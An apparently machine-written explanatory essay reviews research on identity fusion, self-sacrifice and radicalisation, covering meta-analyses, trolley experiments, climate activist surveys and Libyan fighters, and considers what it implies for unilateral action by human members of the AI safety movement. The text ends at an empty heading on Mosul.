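# Identity fusion, self-sacrifice and unilateral action in AI safety movements

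## Identity fusion, self-sacrifice and acting alone: the basic ideas

Identity fusion is a psychological state in which a person feels at one with a group, another person or a cause. Fused people keep a strong sense of themselves as individuals and put that self at the service of what they are fused with. The social psychologists William Swann, of the University of Texas, and Ángel Gómez, of Spain's distance-learning university, UNED, began working on the idea in 2005 to find out why some people will die or kill for a group. Their work followed the 2001 attacks on New York and the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

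Most of the research since then has dealt with nations, religions, fighters and football clubs, but the puzzle of what people will do when they feel at one with a cause they believe will save the world arises in any movement whose members think the stakes are enormous. Some people in the AI safety movement, which works to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence, believe something close to this. A few have gone to jail or on hunger strike. Most go to work and write papers, and a theory of commitment should account for them too.

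### Fusion and identification

Social identification, the older concept, means seeing oneself as a member of a group. Henri Tajfel and John Turner built a theory around it in the 1970s, mainly to explain prejudice between groups. In their account, as either the group self or the personal self becomes more active, the other becomes less so. The more a woman thinks of herself as a Spaniard, the less her personal traits affect what she does, and the more interchangeable her compatriots seem to her. Very little is needed to trigger this process. In experiments, strangers sorted into groups openly at random have favoured their own group without having met anyone in it. Gómez, Buhrmester and colleagues (2011), in *On the Nature of Identity Fusion*, point out that such loyalty is to the group as a category and need not lead anyone to help a particular member in trouble.

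According to Swann and Gómez, a fused person's personal and social selves are active at the same time, and the person thinks of the group as something like a family. *Comprehensive Identity fusion theory (CIFT)*, a 2024 revision of the theory by Swann, Klein and Gómez, describes how party supporters reacted to the 2008 elections in the United States and Spain. Supporters who identified with their party and supporters who were fused with it both enjoyed its victories. When the party lost, those who identified with it distanced themselves from the defeat, while fused supporters mourned it.

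### Four principles

Swann, Jetten and colleagues (2012), in *When group membership gets personal*, gave the theory its first full statement, and it rested on four principles.

The first basic idea is personal agency. A lifeboat station volunteer who merely belongs to the group might report a leak in the boathouse roof, while a fused volunteer would soon repair it herself, because she sees the roof as hers and herself as someone who fixes things. To test whether the personal self drives such effort, researchers had high school students sprint, pedal an exercise bike or play dodgeball, expecting physical arousal to heighten the feeling of being able to act. Exercise made the strongly fused students do more for the group, for instance by giving their own money to a member in need.

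Another feature of fusion is synergy, meaning that personal and group identity strengthen each other. For example, if the volunteer's boss at her paid job badly misjudges her character, she might work twice as hard at the station that evening. In the first published paper on fusion, Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2009) gave participants feedback that clashed with how they saw themselves. Strongly fused participants became more willing to say they would fight and die for the group, but weakly fused participants did not. The feedback was unexpectedly flattering, so wounded pride is a poor explanation.

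Fused people also feel tied to individual members, including ones they have never met. A fused football fan might drive two hours at night to pick up a stranded stranger who is wearing the club's scarf. *Identity Fusion, Extreme Pro-Group Behavior, and the Path to Defusion* (Fredman, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2015) reviews over a dozen studies in which strongly fused people said they would die to save individual members, for instance by jumping in front of a runaway trolley. These sacrifices were hypothetical, but fused Americans who felt a family bond with the victims of the Boston Marathon bombing did write them letters of support.

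The final principle is that fusion lasts. The lifeboat volunteer who loses her place on the crew after a quarrel keeps turning up to scrub the deck. When experimenters had group members ostracise a strongly fused participant, the participant became more committed to the group. Swann and colleagues originally called fusion "irrevocable", partly because people's rank order on fusion scores held fairly steady over months, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.62. Correlations of that size still allow considerable changes in rank, and Swann and colleagues now concede that the word was too strong. Average fusion with Spain fell after a royal corruption scandal and two separatist pushes in one region. Feelings about Spain as a whole weakened, but feelings about individual Spaniards and willingness to fight and die did not. Betrayal from inside the group can do more damage. Mosab Hassan Yousef, a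 Hamas fighter, left after he saw its leaders hurting their own members.

### Measuring it

In the quickest measure of fusion, respondents see five drawings of a small circle, representing the self, and a larger one, representing the group, with different amounts of overlap. Only those who pick the drawing with the small circle wholly inside the large one count as fused. In the samples that Gómez and colleagues collected, between 27 and 38 per cent of Spaniards picked that drawing for Spain, 27 per cent of Americans picked it for the United States, and 19 per cent of immigrants to Spain picked it for the country they had left. Because fusion is this common among ordinary people, it cannot by itself be a warning sign. In a later computer version, respondents drag the small circle to where they feel it belongs. In *Recent advances, misconceptions, untested assumptions, and future research agenda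 for identity fusion*, Gómez, Chinchilla and colleagues (2020) recommend this version for people who cannot read.

It is hard to tell from a circle what respondents had in mind, so Gómez and his co-authors also wrote a verbal scale. Respondents rate seven statements from 0 to 6. Some express oneness with the country ("I am one with my country", "My country is me"), and others say that person and country strengthen each other ("I am strong because of my country", "I make my country strong"). On the usual identification scale, people instead report whether criticism of the country feels like an insult, or whether they say "we" when they talk about it. Spaniards averaged about 2 on the fusion statements and more than 3 on the identification ones, so they agreed less readily with the fusion statements. Fusion scores were also more stable. When students took both scales again six months later,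 their two fusion scores correlated at 0.71 and their two identification scores at 0.44.

Researchers still dispute whether the fusion and identification scales measure two different things. In a sample of 1,000 Spanish students, the answers formed two statistical clusters, one for each scale. But the circles correlate at 0.56 with the closest identification scale, and at least one critic, the psychologist Vignoles, regards fusion as a core part of identification and sees no need for a separate concept. Another concern is that one of the verbal fusion scale's seven statements, that the respondent would do more for the country than other members would, is similar to what researchers use the scale to predict, a stated willingness to fight and die. Gómez and colleagues found that these two sets of questions also formed separate clusters, which partly addresses the concern, although the statement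 is still one of intent.

### Where fusion comes from

Researchers have concentrated on two causes of fusion. One is shared suffering. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse argues that people reflect on what an intense, painful event, such as combat or a harsh initiation, meant until it becomes part of how they see themselves. They then see others who went through it as sharing part of their life story. In one experiment, people who recalled the 2011 Christchurch earthquake became more fused with their local community.

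The other cause is a belief in shared essence, something deep that members have in common by blood or conviction. Identical twins report more fusion with each other than fraternal twins do. When researchers prompted strongly fused people to think about either the genes or the values they shared with their group, they felt a stronger sense of family and endorsed extreme sacrifice more. This second result shows that thinking about shared essence affects people who are already fused, not that it causes fusion.

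Swann and his co-authors doubt that pain deserves its prominence in explanations of fusion. Combat also leaves people traumatised and alone, and in a recent study of university students going through hazing, good experiences predicted bonding but bad ones did not. Friends also fuse without any ordeal. *Feeling Understood fosters identity fusion* (Gómez, 2024) proposes that people can fuse through the sense that others see them as they see themselves. In two experiments that Swann and colleagues describe, strengthening that sense made people more fused with their group. This route seems the most relevant to a movement of worried people. Someone whose family finds the worry odd gets understanding and common values in a single evening with people who share it.

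### From groups to causes

The 2012 paper was mostly about groups, though it allowed that someone might fuse with God or a calling. The revised theory, comprehensive identity fusion theory, holds that people can also fuse with a leader, a value, an ideology, an animal or even a brand. The principles had to change because nobody can have a personal relationship with a value such as liberty. Ties to individual members are now thought to help fusion but are no longer required. Synergy between the self and whatever it has joined is still essential.

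Different targets of fusion can compete for a person's loyalty. Most of Donald Trump's supporters in one study were more loyal to Trump than to the Republican Party, while Hillary Clinton's supporters felt more fused with the Democratic Party than with Clinton. Imprisoned jihadists reported more fusion with their religion than with Muslims as a group, and were willing to sacrifice more for it. People can also fuse with a country they don't belong to. After Russia invaded Ukraine, many Spaniards became strongly fused with Ukraine because they cared about democracy and a country's right to defend itself.

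More often, people fuse with several targets that strengthen one another, such as a movement, its leader and its central idea. If these targets separate, a person fused with a value may leave a group that seems to have abandoned it. Swann and colleagues offer the Protestant Reformation and the split in the IRA as examples. This matters for the risk of people acting alone, because a group can tell a fused member to stop, but someone fused with a cause has nobody to do so and must work out what the cause requires.

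In *The Devoted Actor* (2016), the anthropologist Scott Atran combines identity fusion with sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or any other material good. Offering people money to compromise on such a value tends to harden their refusal. A devoted actor is fused with a group and also holds a sacred value, and Atran hypothesises that this combination makes people willing to make great sacrifices and take extreme action, up to killing and dying. He describes a survey that asked 650 Israeli settlers in the West Bank what they would do if a peace deal dismantled their settlements. They were willing to picket and block streets if they thought it would work. Their beliefs about whether violence would work poorly predicted their willingness to use it, and Atran concludes that sacred values were guiding them. *Empirical Evidence for the Devoted Actor Model* (Sheikh, Gómez and Atran,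 2016) tests fusion and sacred values together in two studies, one of them with 260 Moroccans from neighbourhoods with a history of militancy, and reports support for the hypothesis.

Swann's side objects that researchers usually define a sacred value by its effects, such as refusal to negotiate, so calling a value sacred does little to explain why people refuse to negotiate over it. They also point to six studies on gun rights and abortion, in which a measure of fusion with the cause predicted willingness to fight and die better than the usual measure of sacred values. Both objections concern how to measure attachment to a value, and they cast little doubt on the existence of devoted actors. In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) still builds on the idea of devoted actors, and now includes fusion with a value as well as with a group.

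### Belief, sacrifice, harm and acting alone

Believing strongly, sacrificing oneself, harming others and acting without one's allies are different things, and any one of them can occur without another. People who talk about fanatics tend to treat them as one. Self-sacrifice here means accepting suffering or loss, such as hunger, jail or death. Acting alone, or unilateral action, means that one person or a small group takes a step affecting many people without the agreement of others who share their aims.

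People who believe a sacrifice is right are not always willing to make it themselves. When researchers described a trolley about to kill five members of a group, most participants agreed that one person should die in their place. But only participants who were strongly fused with the group tended to say they would sacrifice themselves.

Sacrifice also doesn't imply harm to anyone else. Fredman and colleagues retell a Second World War story about four crewmen on an American bomber who had promised never to abandon one another. When the plane was going down, one of them, a gunner, could not get out of his turret. The other three had planned to jump but stayed with him, which neither harmed nor saved anyone else. The story also shows that sacrifice need not mean acting alone, since the three were keeping a joint pact. But they were disobeying the pilot, who had ordered everyone to jump, so whether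 they acted alone depends largely on whose agreement one counts.

Quakers are a clear example of strong belief without violence. Swann and his co-authors predict that fusion with a pacifist group will be only weakly, or perhaps even negatively, linked to willingness to use violence. They have evidence, however, that fusion is linked to violence mainly when people see a threat to the group. In one study, the link appeared only among those who already thought violence was justified. Strong belief also need not lead people to act alone. A climate scientist convinced that warming threatens millions can spend thirty years writing reports with a committee.

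Violence and unilateral action can occur separately. The Libyan rebels who fought Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 killed people with their comrades' full agreement. A biologist who publishes a recipe for a dangerous virus, after colleagues have pleaded against it, acts alone but uses no violence. The biologist may mean well. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, a harmful act happens more often than it should, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

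### The AI safety movement

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, funders, campaigners and protesters. It has no single organisation, no membership list and nobody who can decide tactics for everyone. The researchers work in universities, in non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, and inside the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They study how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to test them for dangerous abilities. A small number of wealthy donors pay for much of the non-profit work. Some people in the movement expect human extinction unless development stops, while others think catastrophe is unlikely but worth devoting a career to preventing. They also disagree about whether it is acceptable to work for an AI company, and some picket the companies where others in the movement work.

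The campaigners are a smaller and more visible part of the movement. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to agree to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until someone can show that it is safe. Its volunteers write to legislators, hand out leaflets and hold lawful demonstrations. Stop AI, a group from the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban and practises civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and peacefully and accepting arrest. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Both groups publicly commit to nonviolence.

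## What surveys and experiments show about fusion and extreme action

Psychologists have mostly studied fusion and extreme action with questionnaires that ask people how fused they feel with a group and what they would do for it. They then check whether people who feel more fused say they would do more. Varmann, Kruse and colleagues (2023), in *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations*, pooled 90 such studies, which gave 106 results from 36,880 people in nine countries. Two of the six authors, Gómez and Alexandra Vázquez, helped develop the theory they were testing, but the team also searched for unpublished work, which made up about half of the 55 reports they gathered.

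### A strong average and a wide spread

The average correlation between fusion and extreme answers was 0.495, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is large for social psychology. Fusion statistically accounts for about a quarter (0.495 squared) of the variation in people's answers. The rest comes from other things, including noise in the answers.

If a hundred people were split in half twice, once by fusion and once by willingness to do something extreme, and scores followed a bell curve, about 33 of the 50 more fused people would also be in the more willing half, compared with 25 by chance. The other 17 would be less willing than the typical participant, while 17 of the 50 less fused people would be more willing.

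The average also covers very different results. More than 90 per cent of the variation between them reflected real differences, rather than the luck of who took part. Going by the variance in the meta-analysis, the true correlation might be about 0.2 in one setting and 0.7 in another, though Varmann and colleagues warn that their method is poor at estimating this spread. These are the main averages:

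| What the studies measured | Average correlation | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to fight, die or make sacrifices | 0.49 | 87 |
| Extreme collective action, such as joining a violent protest | 0.61 | 7 |
| Hostility to another group | 0.43 | 7 |
| Fusion on the verbal scale | 0.52 | 85 |
| Fusion on the five drawings of circles | 0.41 | 14 |
| Fusion on the computer version with a movable circle | 0.33 | 6 |
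| Fusion with one's own country | 0.48 | 75 |
| Fusion with a group one supports but does not belong to | 0.62 | 10 |

The figure for violent protest is the most relevant to activists, but it rests on only seven results. Most of the evidence concerns people's feelings about their country. Fusion with political groups predicted extreme answers somewhat less well than fusion with countries did, but the difference could be due to chance. The verbal scale has the highest figure of the three fusion measures, perhaps because one of its statements resembles the questions about sacrifice.

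The link was a little weaker in older samples, mainly those with many men. Varmann and colleagues also tested country, type of outcome and choice of scale, but none explained much of the variation between studies. They suspect that conflict and threat bring out a willingness that lies dormant in calmer societies, but they had too few countries to test this. Correcting for missing unfavourable studies lowered the average only slightly, to 0.46, though this correction is unreliable when results differ as much as these do.

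### Fusion against ordinary identification

Identification also predicted extreme answers, with an average correlation of 0.37. In the 30 studies that measured both, the average correlation was 0.48 for fusion and 0.37 for identification. Fusion therefore looks like the better predictor, but its advantage was large in published studies and effectively zero (−0.01) in unpublished ones. Either the unpublished studies were worse, or studies were more likely to be published when fusion was the better predictor. Varmann and colleagues find some reassurance in the 30 matched studies, where publication made no statistically significant difference. However, the test came fairly close to the usual threshold for significance, so the question remains largely open.

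The choice of questionnaire also matters. The most widely used identification scale, by Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth, did about as well as the verbal fusion scale. Respondents say, for instance, whether the group's successes feel like their own. Defenders of fusion theory can argue that such a question already partly measures fusion, while critics can respond that any strongly worded statement of attachment will predict agreement with strongly worded statements about sacrifice. Varmann and colleagues leave both readings open. The circle drawings, which use no such wording, did worse than four of the five identification scales in the comparison.

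People who are more attached to a group clearly tend to give more extreme answers, however this dispute is resolved. There is less evidence that fusion is a special state with special dangers.

### The trolley experiments

Agreeing with a statement is easy, so some researchers have asked people to choose between two bad outcomes. In *Dying and Killing for One's Group* (2010), Swann, Gómez, Dovidio and colleagues used the circle drawings to sort Spaniards into fused and nonfused groups. The participants then read about a runaway trolley heading for five fellow Spaniards, and chose whether to let it kill the five or save them by jumping to their deaths in front of it. Fused participants tended to choose to jump, while nonfused participants were reluctant.

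The researchers then changed the people on the track. Fused Spaniards were willing to die for other Europeans, but not for Americans. In the last version, a fellow Spaniard was about to jump, and his death would set off a chain of events that killed several terrorists. Fused participants endorsed pushing him aside to jump themselves. Because the jump also kills people, this version no longer separates willingness to die from willingness to kill. It is also about as close as this research comes to testing whether people would act alone, although the other Spaniard shares the plan.

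Swann, Gómez and colleagues ran seven more experiments of this kind for *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice* (2014). When they hurried participants, strongly fused people chose self-sacrifice more often and weakly fused people chose it less often, so the choice seems to be closer to an impulse than a calculation for strongly fused people. Raising the number of lives at stake made weakly fused people more willing to sacrifice themselves but did not affect strongly fused people. This is a slight problem for any movement that justifies drastic steps by the number of lives they would save, since its most fused members may be responding to something other than that number.

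A trolley problem also removes most of what makes real political action hard to judge. The participant knows that the five will die and that jumping will save them, and has no time to ask anyone. An activist considering sabotage doesn't know whether people will die or whether sabotage would save them, and usually has months to talk it over. The experiments show that fused people lean towards sacrifice when there is no doubt, but not how they handle doubt, which determines whether a well-meant drastic act does harm.

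### What "fight and die" answers can show

The usual questionnaire combines willingness to suffer for the group with willingness to harm others for it. Its statements include being willing to fight someone who physically threatens another member, being willing to die to save a member's life, and believing that hurting people is acceptable if it protects the group. A high total can therefore reflect either kind of willingness or both.

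*The “Bright Side” of Identity Fusion* (2026) points out that the scale's statements also tend to describe a group in danger. This changes what agreement means, because many people who would never start a fight say they would defend a friend. Paredes et al. (2020), in *Increasing the predictive validity*, likewise found that how well fusion predicts willingness to sacrifice oneself depends on how extreme a situation people have in mind. The correlation therefore depends partly on the situation the questionnaire describes.

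Most of the studies in the meta-analysis measured only what people said they would do, and nobody can ethically test whether a participant will die for Spain. Some research has looked at donations and letters to bombing victims, or interviewed fighters and imprisoned jihadists. This evidence suggests that fusion scores are related to behavior outside the laboratory, but it mostly concerns mild acts or people who were already at war or in jail.

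Even if fusion does affect behaviour, measuring it would be of little use for identifying dangerous individuals. Suppose a movement has 100,000 members, of whom 30,000 are fused and ten will ever commit violence, and that fusion makes violence ten times as likely. About eight of the ten violent members would be fused, but so would about 29,992 people who never hurt anybody. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are reasonable. *Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* (Klein, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 816 people in a conflict-ridden part of the Philippines, 93 per cent of whom were fused with at least one group. The team had also planned to study willingness to harm other groups, but the answers varied too little to analyse.

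### Which way the cause runs

Most of the pooled studies measured fusion and willingness at the same time, so they cannot show that one produces the other. Fusion may make people willing to take risks, but taking risks may also increase fusion, since someone who has spent a night in a cell for a movement has good reason to feel that it is part of her. A third factor, such as a brother's death in a conflict, may also produce both. Varmann and colleagues say their average is probably too high, because effects in psychology generally shrink when researchers move from one-off surveys to experiments or studies that follow people over time.

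Most experiments, like the exercise experiments, start with people who are already fused and increase what they will do for the group, so they don't show that fusion itself causes extreme action. To show that, researchers would have to make some people, chosen at random, more fused and then see what they do. Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025) did the first part in *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*. They asked 216 Spanish students to recall the worst months of the Covid-19 pandemic and 207 others to describe a commute. On a scale from 0 to 6, fusion with Spain averaged 2.59 in the pandemic group and 2.37 in the other. The paper calls the difference highly significant, but given the spread of scores it reports, a gap of 0.22 between groups of this size would just miss the usual threshold for significance, so there may be a misprint. Either way, the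 difference is small, and the study leaves open whether such an increase in fusion would lead people to do more for their country.

### When the target is a cause

Varmann and colleagues included only fusion with people and groups, and left out fusion with values, animals and other causes. The closest their pool comes to fusion with a cause is fusion with a group that someone supports from outside. *Engaging in extreme activism in support of others' political struggles* (2018) studies this kind of solidarity and separates peaceful protest from action that risks a confrontation with armed forces. In that research, left-wing students, members of the general public and foreign volunteer fighters felt fused with the Palestinians or the Kurds. The fighters felt more fused with the Kurds than with their own ethnic groups. Fusion correlated more strongly with extreme answers among such outside supporters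 than among people fused with their own country, perhaps because outside supporters were not born into the struggle and had already chosen to care about it.

The best-known test of fusion with a non-human target followed the death of Cecil, a lion that Oxford University's Wildlife Conservation Research Unit (WildCRU) had been studying. A trophy hunter killed him in Zimbabwe in 2015, and thousands of people then sent the unit more than a million dollars in total. Buhrmester, Burnham and colleagues (2018), in *How Moments Become Movements*, surveyed 992 of these donors that winter and 160 of them again the following summer. The typical respondent was an American woman in her fifties with a degree.

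Donors who had felt worse about the killing of Cecil the lion were more fused with him, and those who felt fused with Cecil tended to feel fused with the research unit too. Between the two surveys, average fusion with the unit rose from 3.05 to 3.26 on the five-drawing scale, while fusion with Cecil stayed about the same. The rise was largest among donors who both kept thinking about the death and saw it as central to their own lives.

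More fused donors were more likely to give again. Some 38 per cent of the 160 had done so, and each step up the fusion scale multiplied the odds by 1.5, which would raise a 38 per cent chance to about 48 per cent. More fused donors also valued wildlife more highly and said they were more engaged in conservation, for example by letting it affect their views of politicians. All of this is lawful, and the researchers do not report asking about anything else. The people who returned for the second survey had been slightly more fused to begin with, and some of the authors worked for the unit receiving the money.

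In the six studies on gun rights and abortion, by contrast, people fused with a cause said they would fight and die for it. Researchers find whichever form of sacrifice they ask about, whether donating or fighting. Fusion with a cause seems to raise people's effort, much as fusion with a group does, but it is less useful for predicting what form that effort will take.

### Harmonious and obsessive passion

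Research on passion distinguishes between harmonious and obsessive passion for a cause, which fusion scales don't do. People with harmonious passion feel strongly about the cause but stay in control of their passion and keep room for the rest of life. People with obsessive passion find the urge hard to control because their self-worth depends on the cause. *The role of moral identity in ideological obsession and violent extremism* (2026) describes how they come to neglect everything unrelated to it. For example, a campaigner with harmonious passion can miss a demonstration for her sister's wedding, while one with obsessive passion would skip the wedding or be preoccupied with the demonstration throughout it.

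Campaigners with obsessive passion and those with harmonious passion are both highly committed, but they differ in what they say about violence. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a systematic review from 2021, reports an estimated association with radicalization more than three times as large for obsessive passion as for harmonious passion. *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (2026), a survey study in 40 countries, found that people high in obsessive passion were more likely to endorse violent means for an ideology, even after adjusting for moral views, emotions and demographics. Harmonious passion showed no stable relation with radical intentions. In a 2013 study of environmental activists, Anne-Sophie Gousse-Lessard, Robert Vallerand and colleagues found that harmonious passion was associated with accepting only mainstream activism, while obsessive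 passion was associated with accepting both mainstream and radical activism.

These results still come from questionnaires, and obsessive passion probably overlaps with fusion. But a fused person, whose personal self stays strong, need not be obsessive, and the fusion scales don't measure whether respondents still see their friends. Some fused people may be dangerous because everything else in their lives has collapsed, and feeling at one with a cause may be fairly harmless without that collapse. To find out, researchers would have to measure both fusion and this collapse in the same activists and follow them over time.

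### Climate activists

Climate activists are a closer comparison than football fans for a movement worried about catastrophe, but there is little fusion research on them. Finnerty (2024), in *Scientists as Activists*, set out to study whether fusion with humanity explained why Extinction Rebellion members accepted arrest. He found that nobody had yet applied fusion directly to environmental activism, and he ended up studying other things, such as how widely people extend their moral concern. Reinhardt and Whitehouse have since connected fusion with humanity to climate action, but the large recent surveys of activists measure identification rather than fusion.

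In these surveys, the most attached members are not consistently the most radical. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* (Hornsey, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,427 supporters of climate action through three surveys over a year. Familiar factors predicted conventional activism: people intended to do more if they had strong moral convictions, felt angry, identified with the group and thought the group could succeed. These factors predicted little or nothing about radical action, which covers law-breaking as well as violence. The best predictor of radical action was a feeling that supporters of climate action have suffered more than their opponents. Youth and personality also mattered.

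Unexpectedly, people in the study with radical intentions felt more warmth and empathy towards opponents of climate action, and believed in climate change less. Radical activists may be more complicated than their reputation, but very few people reported radical intentions, so careless respondents could make up a good part of that group. The negative link with belief is weak evidence until someone replicates it among people who have taken radical action, such as blocking a road.

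Extinction Rebellion's British mailing list comes nearer to that group. Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, invited all 160,103 subscribers to a survey at the end of 2024 and received usable responses from 1,375, less than 1 per cent of those invited. The median age was 63, and 13 per cent of respondents had been arrested for their activism. The researchers asked separately about lawful action, such as petitions and authorised marches, and nonviolent rule-breaking, such as roadblocks, occupations and glueing oneself to things. They left out violence, which they considered less relevant to this movement.

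Identification with the environmental movement was a weak predictor of both lawful action and rule-breaking. Its standardised coefficients in the final analysis were 0.06 for lawful action and 0.03 for rule-breaking, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Personal experience of repression (surveillance, arrest, fines or jail) had a coefficient of 0.30 for rule-breaking, the largest of any factor. Contempt and anger were associated with slightly more willingness to break rules, and fear with slightly less.

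Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues read this as a sign that repression galvanises committed activists. A simpler explanation is that the police mostly arrest people who sit in roads, and people who have done that before are likely to intend to do it again. The analysis adjusts for how often respondents had attended events, but attending an event doesn't necessarily mean breaking the law at it. Still, the survey is useful evidence against treating attachment as the main difference between lawful and disruptive protesters, because almost everyone on such a list is attached.

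### Security and threat

Jack Klein and Brock Bastian propose instead, in *The fusion-secure base hypothesis*, that fusion leads to trust and cooperation in normal conditions, and to hostility only when another group looks threatening. They compare a fused group to what psychologists call a secure base, like the parent a toddler can run back to. People who feel safe and supported in their own group feel able to approach strangers. If they are right, fusion research has found mostly hostility because its questions are mostly about threats.

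In five studies by Klein, Greenaway and Bastian, people more fused with their country or football team were also more willing to trust others, including members of other groups. Fusion predicted this trust better than several measures of identification did. The survey in the Philippines covered a region where Muslims, Christian settlers and indigenous people have a history of violent conflict. Residents fused with their regional group were more open to working with others than residents who weren't, with averages of 6.63 and 6.33 on a seven-point scale. Fused participants also trusted a particular group more than other participants did when they saw that group warmly, but in four of the five pairs of groups, this difference disappeared or reversed when they saw it coldly.

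Klein and colleagues then surveyed 1,576 people in Gambia, Pakistan, Tanzania and Uganda about religious groups. The overall correlation between fusion and willingness to cooperate was only 0.06, too weak to expect fusion alone to bring peace. But fusion was associated with more cooperation among people who thought their own group would benefit, and among those who did not see the other side's gains as their own losses. It had no reliable effect among people who remembered past harm from the other group.

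When the researchers asked people directly whether another group was threatening, the answers changed the effect of fusion in only two of the five Philippine comparisons, and not at all in the other four countries. Klein and colleagues suggest that the question was too blunt, or that the original hypothesis put too much weight on threat and too little on whether cooperation looks worthwhile. The evidence is correlational, like most of the evidence linking fusion to violence, but it does show that high fusion scores can go with hostility in one setting and trust in another.

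The target of fusion matters too. A study that PsyPost reported in *This psychological factor might help unite America or destroy us from within* found that followers fused with Donald Trump tended to see his opponents as an existential threat, while fusion with America was associated with seeing less of a threat. People who fear that AI companies may kill everyone already believe in an existential threat, but some see the companies' staff as enemies and others see them as colleagues who might help. The secure-base hypothesis predicts quite different behaviour from these two groups, even if they are equally fused.

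### How people become less fused

Fusion may sometimes lead to harm, but it also seems to fall without any effort to reduce it. Bautista and colleagues also surveyed 22,826 Spaniards in yearly waves from 2017 to 2022. Average fusion with Spain rose from 2.31 in 2019 to 2.72 in the first year of the pandemic, then fell to 2.21 by 2022. In Ukraine, where they surveyed 1,479 people using a scale from 0 to 1, average fusion with the country rose from 0.71 shortly before the Russian invasion to 0.89 in its early phase. Eight months later it was 0.72, though the war continued. Fusion with democracy rose from 0.65 to 0.77 and then fell to 0.60 over the same period, so fusion with a cause appears to rise and fall as fusion with a country does.

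Each wave surveyed different people, so the figures cannot show whether any individual's feelings changed. The Spanish averages are also so low that Bautista and colleagues question whether they reflect fusion or only mild attachment. Still, the pattern suggests that a crisis can raise fusion for a while but does not keep it high. If a movement recruits during a moment of alarm, many of its newly devoted members may become less devoted within a year.

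Attempts to loosen fusion have had modest results. When researchers weakened people's ties to a group or its members in experiments, people felt less fused at the time, but their lasting tendency towards fusion did not drop. Former terrorists who have distanced themselves from their old comrades endorse less extreme behaviour, but it's hard to know whether the distance changed their views or resulted from them.

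Klein and colleagues are wary of defusion as a general remedy, because it takes away the group that makes people feel safe. They think it suits groups organised around violence, and that for other groups it makes more sense to change how members see outsiders. They also cite the Twinning Project, which tries to reduce reoffending by building prisoners' ties to local football clubs. For a mostly peaceful movement, these alternatives seem more sensible than defusion, because cutting a frightened activist off from colleagues who would argue against violence could remove the people best placed to prevent it.

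### No data on AI safety supporters

Nobody appears to have measured identity fusion in the AI safety movement, so any claim that the movement is unusually fused, or that its fused members are the ones likely to do something drastic, is a guess. The correlation of 0.495 may not hold for AI safety supporters, since it comes largely from Spaniards and Americans answering questions about their countries.

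A useful study would ask separately about fusion with the movement, with a particular organisation, with humanity and with the goal of preventing catastrophe, because these could have opposing effects. It would also measure obsessive passion. It would have separate questions on lawful campaigning, peaceful law-breaking, hunger strikes, property destruction and violence, and would ask whether respondents would go ahead if others in the movement objected, which the usual scales leave out. Honest respondents would be hard to find. Extinction Rebellion's survey reached under 1 per cent of a friendly mailing list, and anyone seriously planning violence would have strong reason not to respond.

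## Fighters in Libya and Iraq

Interviews with people at war provide evidence closer to real sacrifice than trolley problems do. In July 2011, four months into the Libyan revolution, the Oxford researcher Brian McQuinn joined a relief convoy to the city of Misrata. He found that the rebels had started in bands of three to five and were growing into battalions whose members prayed, slept and fought together. Harvey Whitehouse joined him as the war was ending, and they persuaded the city's revolutionary leaders to let them survey 179 civilians who had joined one of four battalions. About half had fought on the front line, and the rest had done support work such as repairing vehicles or driving ambulances.

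### Battalion or family

The researchers measured fusion with the circle drawings. According to the University of Oxford's *Study finds brothers in arms ‘bond like family’* (2014), 99 per cent of front-line fighters were fused with their families, 97 per cent with their own battalion and 96 per cent with fighters in other battalions. Only 1 per cent of those surveyed were fused with Libyans who supported the revolution but had not joined a battalion.

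Since nearly everyone was fused with several groups, the researchers also asked which one came first. Among front-line fighters, 45 per cent chose their battalion over their family. Whitehouse's article in The Conversation, *Libyan bands of brothers show how deeply humans bond in adversity*, gives a figure of 28 per cent for support staff. With about 90 people in each role, the 17-point gap is unlikely to be chance, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 points.

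The sample was also a small part of the rebel forces. Misrata alone had 236 registered armed groups with almost 40,000 members, according to an eNews Park Forest report on McQuinn's later research. The survey could not include anyone who had died for a battalion.

In *Devoted actors sacrifice for close comrades and sacred cause*, Atran, Sheikh and Gomez (2014) point out that the study had no real comparison group, because practically everyone in it was fused and involved in the fighting, so it can't show that fused people are more likely than others to take up arms. They also object that nobody asked the fighters about their values.

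### Did combat create the bond?

Front-line fighters may have put their battalion first because of what they went through together, or the people most attached to their battalion may have gone to the front. In *Dying for the group*, his 2018 general theory of self-sacrifice, Whitehouse accepts that the Libyan survey cannot show which explanation is right. He turns to a survey of 380 American Vietnam War veterans, who had little say in where the army sent them. Those who had been through more distressing combat were more fused with their fellow fighters, and this fusion partly explained their willingness to make sacrifices for other veterans.

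This is better evidence that combat creates fusion, although the veterans were recalling battles from decades earlier, and those who still felt close to their old comrades may have remembered the battles differently. If combat does create fusion, high fusion among soldiers is little help in predicting who will choose to fight.

The bond often seems to come first too. Salim Jawha, a colonel who left Gaddafi's army on the first day of the revolution, told Whitehouse that the early rebels called their friends and asked whether they wanted to die. Atran and his co-authors report that about three in four foreign fighters in Syria volunteered in groups of friends. They suggest that one or two friends come to hold a sacred value, the others adopt it, and the group then fuses around it.

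In the Moroccan survey that tested the devoted actor model, only people who were fused with a family-like group and also held sharia sacred were, on average, more willing than unwilling to make major sacrifices. The respondents were not at war, so combat does not complicate the results, but the survey measured only what they said they would do.

### The front line near Mosul

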